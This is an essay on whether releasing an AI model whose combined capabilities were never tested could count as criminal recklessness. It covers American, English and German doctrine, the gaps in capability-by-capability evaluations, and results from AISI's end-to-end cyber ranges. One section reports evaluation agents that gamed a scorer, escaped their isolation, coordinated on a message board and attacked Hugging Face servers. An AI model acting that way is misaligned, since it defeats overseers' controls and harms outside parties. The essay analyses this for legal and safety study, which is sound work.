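# Criminal recklessness and the release of AI systems whose combined capabilities are hard to assess

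## What recklessness means in criminal law and where a release decision fits

Recklessness is one of the mental states that criminal law uses to separate crimes from accidents. Roughly, a person is reckless when she knows that her conduct carries a serious risk of harm and goes ahead without a good enough reason. Most of the case law concerns cars, guns and fires, but the concept could also apply to a company that develops and releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

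Developers often test an AI system's abilities one at a time before release. They might check separately whether it can find flaws in software, write working attack code, and work for hours without supervision. Each result may look tolerable alone, but a system with all three abilities might still be able to shut down a hospital's network for anyone who asked. This is a combined-capability risk, which arises when several capabilities work together and does not show up in tests of each one alone. If a developer released such a system and people died, prosecutors would have to decide whether anybody had committed a crime. They would probably focus on recklessness, since few people would suppose that the developer wanted the deaths or was certain they would happen.

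### The Model Penal Code test

The best-known American definition comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes completed in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors. The code is not itself law, but state legislatures copied parts of it, some much more than others. Under section 2.02(2)(c), as reprinted in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a person is reckless about an element of an offence, such as a death, when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the element exists or will follow from what he does. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. The test has four parts: a risk, awareness of it, the lack of a justification, and the gross deviation.

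The Model Penal Code requires the risk to be substantial but doesn't specify a probability. Simons (2022) describes two readings in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, an essay from 2003 (*mens rea* is the legal term for a guilty mind). Substantiality might be a fixed threshold, so that a defendant must see at least, say, a 5% chance of the harm, whatever the harm or his reasons. Or the required probability might vary, so that a 1% chance of death counts although a 1% chance of a lesser injury would not. Simons finds some support for each reading in the official commentary. The Colorado Supreme Court adopted the second in *People v. Hall* (2000), reasoning that firing a revolver with one bullet in it creates a substantial risk even though the chance of death is at most one in six.

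If an AI developer puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1%, that risk is below a fixed 5% threshold but well above any plausible sliding one. The sliding reading is surely better, because a fixed 5% threshold would let people knowingly run a 4% chance of killing thousands for no reason at all.

Other jurisdictions also differ on how likely the foreseen harm must be, as the table in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* shows. In Victoria, the accused must have foreseen that harm was probable, meaning likely, and knowing that it "might occur" is not enough. In New South Wales, foreseeing that harm is possible suffices for offences against the person other than murder. A developer who foresaw that releasing a system might injure someone, but not that it probably would, could therefore be reckless in New South Wales but not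 in Victoria.

Awareness is a more difficult requirement than likelihood. The defendant must have noticed the risk himself, however obvious it would have been to anyone else. Simons reads the commentary as requiring awareness only that the risk was substantial, while Joshua Dressler, another criminal-law scholar, would also require awareness that it was very likely unjustifiable. Simons's reading makes better sense, because under Dressler's, a zealot who was sure his cause was worth the casualties could escape conviction. An executive's sincere belief that a model's benefits outweigh the deaths it may cause is therefore no defence.

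People who see a risk but wrongly conclude that it is tiny are harder to classify. Simons collects cases that point in different directions. In *People v. Strong*, the defendant claimed he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him without doing harm, and he put three knives and a hatchet into a man's chest. The man died. New York's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him only of negligent homicide, because it could have found that he failed to perceive the risk. An Arizona court reasoned similarly about a youth who thought he could ride a shopping cart on two wheels through a busy car park without hitting anything. But a Texas court upheld a verdict of reckless manslaughter after a "quick-draw" game with a loaded gun, and it seems to have found the defendant's own estimate of the danger irrelevant. A developer who is sure that the safeguards will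 hold presents the same difficulty.

Even a large risk may be justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains Hawaii's version of the test, quotes the Reporter (chief author) of the Model Penal Code on this point. The Reporter used the example of a surgeon to explain that a person serving a proper purpose can create a substantial risk without being reckless.

The requirement of gross deviation excludes ordinary bad judgment. The jury decides whether the defendant's conduct was a gross deviation, and his own opinion does not settle the question. Precautions can matter too. In *People v. Reagan* (1999), which Simons also discusses, an employer had consulted city officials and warned its workers to keep clear of a dangerous pressurised water pipe. New York's highest court found no reckless endangerment because the defendants had taken steps to avert the risk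 rather than disregarding it. Developers that have safeguards would no doubt cite that case. But Simons notes a difficulty with the wider idea behind it, since a person may make real efforts to reduce a risk and still recognise that the remaining risk is substantial.

### One collision, four states of mind

The code treats recklessness as a less serious mental state than purpose or knowledge, but a more serious one than criminal negligence. A single road death can illustrate all four. Suppose a woman drives past a school at the end of the day and hits and kills a boy on the crossing.

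If the driver recognised the boy and steered at him because she wanted him dead, she acted purposely. If she had no wish to hurt anybody but drove through a crossing full of children to escape the police, she acted knowingly, because she was aware that a death was practically certain. If she saw a few children crossing, realised she might not be able to stop in time, and did not slow down because she was late for a meeting, she acted recklessly. If she missed two signs and a flashing light and never thought she might hit anyone, she was criminally negligent, provided that missing them was a gross departure from reasonable care. The code's definition of negligence does not cover a smaller lapse, though a civil court may well make her pay damages.

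Knowledge differs from recklessness in how likely the driver thinks the death is, while negligence differs from both in that she doesn't see the risk at all. Under the code, proof of a more serious mental state satisfies a requirement for a less serious one, so a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness can do so by proving knowledge. If a statute doesn't specify a mental state, the code's default is recklessness. Many states declined to adopt that default, though Simons reported in 2003 that eleven had adopted it.

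Greenberg (2023), in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction*, argues that awareness matters because a person who is aware of a risk is better placed to respond to it than one who is not, and is therefore more to blame for failing to. He also argues that a person can be aware of a risk without thinking about it at the time. A driver who shifts to a lower gear for a roundabout knows that she needs to, though she may not think about it. If Greenberg is right, an executive who read a warning in March is still aware of it when she approves a release in June, even if she is thinking about something else.

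### English and German law

English law once abandoned this emphasis on awareness and later returned to it. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter from a wall to steal the money in it, and the escaping gas made a woman next door ill. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that he was guilty only if he had foreseen that this kind of harm might follow and had gone on regardless. In *R v Caldwell* (1981), a case about a hotel fire, a majority of the House of Lords, then the highest court, widened recklessness so that a person who created an obvious risk to property could be reckless without giving the risk any thought.

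The *Caldwell* test led to the conviction of two boys aged 11 and 12. According to the case report in Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, they set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had appreciated any risk of the fire spreading, but *Caldwell* obliged the judge to direct the jury by reference to a reasonable man, with no allowance for age. In *R v G* (2003) the House of Lords allowed their appeal and rejected the *Caldwell* test. The Lords reasoned that it is not clearly blameworthy to do something risky if one genuinely did not perceive the risk. Such a person may be stupid or unimaginative, but neither failing should expose anyone to conviction of a serious crime. A defendant is now reckless about a result only if he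 realised that it might happen and it was unreasonable to run that risk given what he knew of the situation.

If *Caldwell* had survived and courts had applied it to AI, a developer who never thought about how capabilities combine could have been reckless whenever the danger was obvious to others. Since *R v G*, prosecutors have to show that somebody was aware of the danger. According to CaseMine's *BCZ [2025] EWCA Crim 1465*, the Court of Appeal heard argument in a child-cruelty case in 2025 on whether the requirement of unreasonableness applies only to recklessness about results or also to recklessness about the manner of an act. It did not decide the point.

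Germany has no category of recklessness. Its criminal code punishes intentional conduct, and punishes negligence only where a provision expressly covers it, so judges must classify knowing risk-taking as either intentional or negligent. They do this using conditional intent, which lawyers elsewhere call *dolus eventualis*. Someone who causes a death he knew was possible has killed intentionally if he had reconciled himself to it for the sake of his goal, but is guilty of conscious negligence if he seriously trusted that it would not happen. The woman who was late for her meeting could fall into either category, depending on what she told herself about the children. The maximum sentence for negligent killing is five years in prison, which is ordinarily the minimum for intentional killing. German courts struggled with the case of two men who raced through central Berlin in 2016 and killed another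 motorist. The Federal Court of Justice quashed the first murder convictions in 2018, and in 2020 it upheld one of the two from the retrial.

Under German law, a developer who seriously trusted that the safeguards would hold would not be guilty of intentional killing, even if they saw a considerable risk. Under the American test for recklessness, that trust helps only if it led the developer to believe the risk was insubstantial.

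Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, has borrowed from the German concept to propose a different definition of recklessness for English-speaking countries. He argues that a reckless person accepts the risk as one worth taking, and that some people show this acceptance by failing to notice the risk. One of his examples is a man who violently attacks another without ever considering that he might kill him. Greenberg objects that accepting a risk means responding to a fact, and that nobody can respond to a fact he is unaware of. The objection seems correct about acceptance, but it has the uncomfortable result that a company too indifferent to wonder what its model could do would be negligent at most.

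### Which crimes recklessness can support

Recklessness leads to criminal liability only as part of an offence, and many offences require more than recklessness. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practitioners on generative AI, most ordinary American criminal statutes require that the defendant acted knowingly, and the unpredictability of these systems arguably shields the people who build them where a statute requires knowledge or wilfulness. The relevant offences are therefore those that require only recklessness.

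Under the Model Penal Code, a person who recklessly causes a death commits manslaughter. New York's jury instruction on second-degree manslaughter, reprinted in Law of Self Defense's *NY CJI2d 125.15 Manslaughter in the Second Degree (Reckless Homicide)*, covers conduct that "creates or contributes to" the risk, which can include an act that was one cause among several. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford Motor Company with the similar offence of reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded the danger to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. *Artificial Guilt?* treats the case as proof that prosecutors can bring such a charge against a manufacturer and as a sign of how hard it is to win a conviction.

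Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits the misdemeanour of reckless endangerment by recklessly putting someone else in danger of death or serious injury. No one has to be hurt, so in principle a release could qualify even if nothing went wrong afterwards. England has no general offence of this kind. Its courts apply the *R v G* test to criminal damage and to non-fatal offences against the person.

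Extreme recklessness can support a murder conviction. The Model Penal Code reserves this for defendants who show extreme indifference to the value of human life, and Simons gives the example of a person who fires a gun into an occupied house. In the California case *People v. Knoller*, the owner of two large dogs had been warned about them repeatedly, and in some thirty incidents they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. She kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building until they killed a neighbour. The California Supreme Court held that the state's version of this crime requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life, "no more, and no less". In England recklessness is never enough for murder, which requires an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm.

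### What a release consists of

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Releasing the model means letting people outside the company use it. Before release, staff run evaluations, in which they give the model tasks and score what it does. A component test evaluates one capability with the others absent or held fixed, such as a set of questions about virology. An end-to-end test checks whether the system can complete a whole harmful task with all its capabilities available. Both kinds of result depend on the test conditions, including the tools the testers provide and how hard they try to draw out the model's best performance, so a failed task shows only that the model failed under those conditions.

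Large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish safety frameworks, policies that tie capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. If a model crosses a threshold for, say, help with biological weapons, the framework sets out the safeguards the company must have in place before offering it to anyone. Developers usually publish a system card with each model, which reports its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card may be evidence of what the company knew as well as of the care it took.

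Companies differ in who decides whether to release a system. Commonly, an evaluation team reports its results, an internal safety group compares them with the framework and recommends a decision, and a few senior executives approve or refuse the release. The decision is then a voluntary act with a date, as criminal law requires. For example, according to Judiciary UK's *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the handbook on directing juries, English judges should make clear to juries that the prosecution must prove the required knowledge or suspicion at the time of the alleged offence. But several people share the work, and perhaps none of them knows all the relevant facts, which makes it hard to say whose state of mind counts as the company's.

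The executives also choose how widely to release the model. With limited access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and admits selected users, whom it can monitor and cut off. A general release opens the model to the public through an app or a programming interface. The developer still holds the weights and can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but it knows far less about who is using it. With open weights, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards, train it further and connect it to other tools, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Even if the model and test results are the same, a risk that is reasonable with fifty vetted laboratories may be grossly unreasonable with open weights.

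Prosecutors have already considered a related case, in which a self-driving car operating in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Artificial Guilt?* recounts that they found "no basis for criminal liability" on the part of the company or its engineers, and that the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, faced charges instead. It takes the outcome to show how hard it is to hold a technology's makers criminally liable unless they clearly foresaw the harm or disregarded a known risk.

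### A risk that no test has measured

Suppose every component test came back acceptable, nobody ran an end-to-end test, and nobody at the company can quantify the combined danger. Could anyone there have consciously disregarded that danger?

Not having a figure for the risk is no defence in itself, because recklessness depends on what the person believed. The woman who was late for her meeting had no figure either, and few dangerous things have known odds the way a revolver does. Drawing on work by David Treiman, Simons suggests in a footnote that a person who knows he has little idea how large a risk is, but realises that it could well be substantial, may properly be described as conscious of a substantial risk. Simons is tentative about this, but the description seems right. An executive who knows that nobody has tested the combination, and who thinks it could well prove lethal, is much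 more like the driver who saw the children than the driver who missed the signs.

Awareness of a risk must still have a lower limit. English courts have set one for suspicion, a separate mental element in money-laundering and terrorism offences. According to Judiciary UK's handbook, the defendant must think there is a more than fanciful possibility that the relevant facts exist, and a vague feeling of unease is not enough. Without a similar limit for recklessness, every release would meet the requirement of awareness, because everyone in the industry knows that models sometimes turn out to have abilities their makers did not expect.

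A strict requirement of awareness has the opposite fault of favouring developers who do not look for risks. Simons cites the view of George Fletcher, a criminal-law theorist, that a car manufacturer which negligently fails to investigate safety at all is more culpable than one which investigates and then balances cost and safety badly. The code's usual ranking reverses that order, because only the manufacturer that investigated was aware of the risk. The doctrine of wilful blindness, which covers people who suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it, partly corrects this. It does not cover a developer who honestly believed that good test results for the components showed the whole system was safe. Whether an informed developer can still honestly make that mistake depends on how much such tests are known to miss.

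## Why testing capabilities one at a time can miss the danger of the whole

Developers mostly apply their safety frameworks to one kind of danger at a time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve companies with published policies. Most of these policies set capability thresholds to compare with test results.

### How a capability threshold works

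A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sets out a procedure for assessing the risk of misuse. Staff first work out how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, including who that person is and which parts of the work the person and the model would each do. They then write tasks that stand in for the abilities the person would need, and choose a score at which misuse becomes possible. If the model scores below it, the company can argue that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no special safeguards. Otherwise, the company adds safeguards, and testers attack them to find out whether they are good enough.

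A model can improve between rounds of testing, so companies may also set an alert to trigger before it reaches the dangerous level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind policy on "early warning evaluations", which have an "alert threshold" for this purpose. The current version of that policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still starts by identifying capability levels.

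Version 2 of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sorts dangers into three categories, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI put long-range autonomy in a separate list of research categories, for which it was still developing tests, and removed persuasion from the framework.

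Suppose a model writes a convincing email to a hospital clerk, uses the password she sends back to enter the network, and works through the night until it reaches the patient records. Under that version of the policy, only the break-in belongs to a tracked category. A good cybersecurity test would pick up some of the persuasion and some of the overnight work, but the categories don't ensure that a test will.

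Within a category, a component test holds many conditions fixed. Testers checking whether a model can write attack code may give it the flaw to attack, so the score doesn't measure whether it can find one. They choose the model's tools and limit how much computing it can use. They start it from a clean setup that the earlier stages of a real attack might not have produced. They often run each copy of the model alone.

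Testing capabilities one at a time can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, notes that a strong score on a reasoning task does not show that a model can plan or use tools reliably, while several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action if a suitable workflow combines them. It recommends examining the abilities both separately and as they interact in the deployed system. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, criticises safety frameworks for relying on fixed benchmarks to trigger safeguards, because a capability score does not directly measure risk.

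Developers would reply that they don't rely on scores alone. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it also makes holistic assessments and explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. In August 2026 OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as tests when it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The reply is fair, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the Google DeepMind policy it reviewed only half marks for tracking risks, and advised the company to monitor indicators other than capabilities and view them together.

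### Three stages, an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An unskilled attacker must pass three stages to carry out a harmful task. Without AI, his chances of passing them are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. If the stages are independent, meaning that passing one does not change his chance of passing another, his chance of completing the task is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The model's developer has decided to raise an alarm if the model increases that chance to 0.01.

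The model can raise the chance of success at every stage to 0.5. But the testers study one stage at a time. Volunteers use the model for that stage, and the testers assume that the attacker will manage the other two without it.

| Stages at which the model helps | Chance of completing the whole task | Alarm line of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005 | Below |
| First only | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 | Below |
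| Second only | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 | Below |
| Third only | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0025 | Below |
| Second and third | 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 | Above |
| First and either of the others | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 | Above |
| All three | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | Above |

Every component test result is under the line, yet an attacker who uses the model at every stage succeeds one time in eight. The model makes him ten times as likely to pass the first stage and five times as likely to pass each of the other two. These gains multiply, so he becomes 250 times as likely to complete the task. A cautious manager who instead added the three separate increases to the starting figure would get only 0.009, which is still under the line.

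The developer in this example has all the figures it needs, and any of its staff could multiply them in a minute. The developer would therefore find it hard to argue that the danger could not have been discovered, though this would not prove that anyone had noticed it.

Real stages are rarely independent, so multiplying the chances measured for each stage alone usually gives the wrong chance for the whole task. The correct figure is the chance of passing the first stage, times the chance of passing the second for someone who has passed the first, times the chance of passing the third for someone who has passed both. Component tests don't measure these conditional chances. If each stage has a chance of 0.5 when tested alone, the chance for the whole task could be anything from 0 to 0.5. It would be 0.5 if the same half of all attackers passed every stage, perhaps because they follow the model's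 instructions carefully. It would be 0 if everyone who passed the first two stages set off an alarm that blocked the third.

Dependence also changes the attacker's chance of success without AI, sometimes in the developer's favour. If the few people who can pass the hardest stage unaided can always pass the other two, then 5% of attackers would succeed without AI. The model would raise that to as much as 50%, a serious increase, but it would make an attacker ten times as likely to succeed, not 250 times. A developer that assumes independence can therefore overstate its model's contribution while understating the total danger.

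Persistence also raises the risk. If the attacker can try each stage three times, with an independent 0.5 chance of success each time, he has a 0.875 chance of passing any one stage and about a 0.67 chance of passing all three stages. With only one try at each, his chance of passing all three is 0.125. A model that keeps going after failures can therefore be far more dangerous than one with the same scores on single attempts.

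A dangerous combination can also include weak abilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that high competence in some areas combined with incompetence in others often opens new routes to harm. For instance, a system might be excellent at breaking into computers but bad at recognising which ones it may attack. Testers who look only for dangerous strengths would miss that combination.

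### Why nobody can test every combination

Evaluators could also test capabilities in combination, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Ten capabilities form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. Twenty capabilities form 1,048,555.

Each combination would need several runs, because models succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Ten capabilities form 1,013 combinations of two or more, so testers would have to design 1,013 realistic tests and, at ten runs each, carry out 10,130 runs. That count also leaves out everything around the model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that risk depends on the tools a system uses and on how systems are organised and work together, as well as on the size of the model.

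Defenders of current practice can answer that nobody needs to run 1,013 tests, because a released model has all ten capabilities at once and can use whichever it needs in an end-to-end test. On this view, a few well-chosen tasks will cover the combinations that a real attacker would use. In the invented example, one end-to-end test with enough attempts would give a figure near 0.125, even if the testers did not know how the stages depend on one another.

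This answer is mostly right, and it is a good reason to think that a developer that ran only component tests did too little. But testers must then list harmful tasks instead of combinations, and the public may find tasks they never thought of. A failed attempt is also weak evidence against rare successes, and even a 1% success rate is far too high to overlook if the task could kill thousands of people. If a model could complete a task 1% of the time, there would be about a 90% chance that ten runs would all fail, and testers would need roughly 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

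*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test models on a cyberattack from start to finish. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires chaining together many kinds of work, from surveying the network to stealing credentials and moving between machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones to score partial progress. The model has standard security tools and may use up to 100 million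 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI's other tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that even the expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a range that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours to complete.

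In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The easier single-skill tests did little to distinguish the models. According to UC Today, a trade publication, Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, but several other leading models had broadly similar scores. Those results alone gave little reason to think that only one of the models could take over a whole network.

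If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, which they are not, a model that passed each step 96.3% of the time would finish about 3 runs in 10, and one that passed each step 98.4% of the time would finish about 6 in 10. On a test of single steps, the difference between the two models would look like noise.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in training) had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier one had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result points the same way. AISI concludes that its estimates can change with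 later versions of one model, even without a new release. A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases another should therefore be careful about relying on the earlier results.

By then, models were close to the maximum score on the narrow tests. Six of AISI's separate tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, although AISI had limited both to 2.5 million tokens per task. These single-skill scores were better than the end-to-end ones. A model that almost never failed a separate task still failed 4 runs in 10 on one range and 7 in 10 on the other. Component results can therefore overstate or understate what a model can do when it combines its skills, so raising them by a standard amount won't correct them. Evaluators can measure that combined ability only by running the whole task.

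Even this end-to-end test leaves out the first and last stages of a real attack. AISI gives the model access to the network at the start, and the test stops before anyone uses what the model has stolen. The ranges also have no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access, but cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. An executive who read this finding would know of a real danger to some organisations but would still have no figure for the danger to a large hospital.

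### The Hugging Face incident

Danger can also come from many copies of a system working together. Developers increasingly run models as agents, giving them tools and letting them act over many steps without supervision. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, lists as an open research question what coordinated agents can do that single agents cannot. OpenAI accidentally learned part of the answer in July 2026.

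OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag, a string of data that proves success. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that agents that were stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. From 8 July, agents got around the controls that isolated them, left messages for one another on an improvised message board, and reached the internet. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the unsolved 198. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, an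 outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

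No human directed the attack. The agents' recorded reasoning suggests they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could pass without solving their tasks properly. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

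One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients delegated parts of their work. To get information for the rest, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. An agent working alone could not have gained from such a sacrifice, because its run would have been over. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that pooling their work amplified the agents' capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

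The evidence for that is good but not conclusive. Nobody has run the same number of agents, with the same computing budget, in real isolation to see how far they would get. The number of agents alone would explain some of the success. In the invented example above, a single attacker with a 1 in 2,000 chance is hardly worth worrying about, but if 1,200 of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45%. A message board then makes that one success available to all of them. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents never found the general method they sought for fooling the scorer, and that some of the coordination may have distracted them. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

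OpenAI's technical report warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". The warning is about network security, but the same reasoning applies to assessing a model's abilities separately before release.

Something similar happened with the warnings. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating through a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised part of the research infrastructure. They repaired it, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet know about the message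 board or understand what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them should have prompted an earlier response. Perhaps each warning looked manageable to the people who received it, and only someone who had seen them all would have been alarmed.

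### What the incident shows about released systems

The incident took place during testing, and OpenAI had not released the model that caused most of the damage. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, but without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The incident therefore does not show that ordinary customers' agents were likely to attack other companies.

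OpenAI has some evidence that they weren't. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public product's instructions and surrounding software. In preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after it knew what had gone wrong. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but thought the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. It is also hard to judge how reassuring a hundredfold reduction is without knowing the original rate and how many agents customers are running.

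The incident shows that the unreleased prototype was not the only model with abilities of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a much smaller part, but one of them reproduced an attack that ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. Those agents differed from the ones customers use mainly in their safeguards. With open weights, anyone could run a thousand copies at once without those safeguards.

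The incident also shows that a test can fail because of something the testers took for granted. OpenAI meant to measure what separate agents could do, but the agents did not stay separate. Before August 2026, a developer might have honestly believed that good results from isolated agents were enough to judge how they would behave in a group. An executive who has read the reports on this incident would find that belief much harder to maintain, although he could not learn from them what his own model will do.

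## Knowing a release is dangerous without knowing how

An executive who has read about the Hugging Face incident might approve the release of her company's next model thinking only "this is dangerous", with no idea what the model will do. Criminal-law theorists have argued about that state of mind for more than twenty years, mostly in connection with bad driving.

### Opaque recklessness

In *Opaque Recklessness* (2001), the American criminal-law theorist Kimberly Ferzan calls people opaquely reckless when they know that their conduct is dangerous but do not consciously think through which harm they are risking or why. Suppose a driver runs a red light, thinking "this is dangerous", and kills a pedestrian. To convict her of manslaughter under the Model Penal Code, a jury would have to find that she consciously disregarded a risk of death. But she was not thinking about death or any other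 specific harm.

Ferzan believes such people deserve punishment because they choose to do something they know to be dangerous. The law can also deter them, since they know enough to stop. But she warns that courts may be treating them as reckless in the ordinary sense, which would overstate their guilt. She considers and rejects four ways of dealing with them.

The simplest approach is for the court to fill in the specific harm afterwards. The driver chose to risk harm, and the harm turned out to be a death, so the court treats her as having chosen to risk a death. Ferzan objects that this misunderstands mental states. The driver's thought came before she hit anyone, but if she had hit a parked van instead, the court would have to treat the same thought as one about damaging a van. Similarly, a developer with a vague misgiving would count as having been conscious of a risk of poisoning, or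 of a power cut, depending on what a stranger later did with the model.

A prosecutor could instead blame the driver for an earlier decision not to think about the danger. Ferzan doubts that people can will themselves not to be conscious of a risk. Even if they can, the earlier decision may have been just as opaque, because the driver would have made it before thinking about why there was a danger. A company can avoid learning about a danger much more easily, by deciding not to run a test.

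In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), Antony Duff argues that people can be reckless about a risk they never noticed. He describes recklessness as "practical indifference", an attitude that people display in what they do, whatever they feel, though his later theory is about accepting a risk. His main example is Miller, a Scottish robber who hit his victim on the head with a piece of wood so hard that the man died. Miller may have been so intent on the robbery that he never noticed the blow might kill. Duff thinks this makes no moral difference, because Miller could have missed such an obvious risk only if he cared nothing for his victim's life. Duff also mentions a bridegroom who misses his wedding because it slipped his mind in the pub, which is a poor excuse because forgetting it shows how little he cared.

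English judges have sometimes reasoned in the same way. In *Sheppard*, a child-neglect case, Lord Diplock thought it enough that a parent was unaware of a risk to his child's health because he did not care whether the child was at risk.

Ferzan wants recklessness to require a conscious choice to take a risk, and Miller made no such choice if he noticed no risk. She has a similar complaint about Kenneth Simons, who has proposed a desire-based hierarchy of mental states alongside the usual belief-based one. She thinks his approach would lead to punishing people who simply do not care enough. Simons later accepted part of this criticism in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), where he says courts must ask whether the defendant's choices and actions displayed an uncaring attitude, not just whether he had one.

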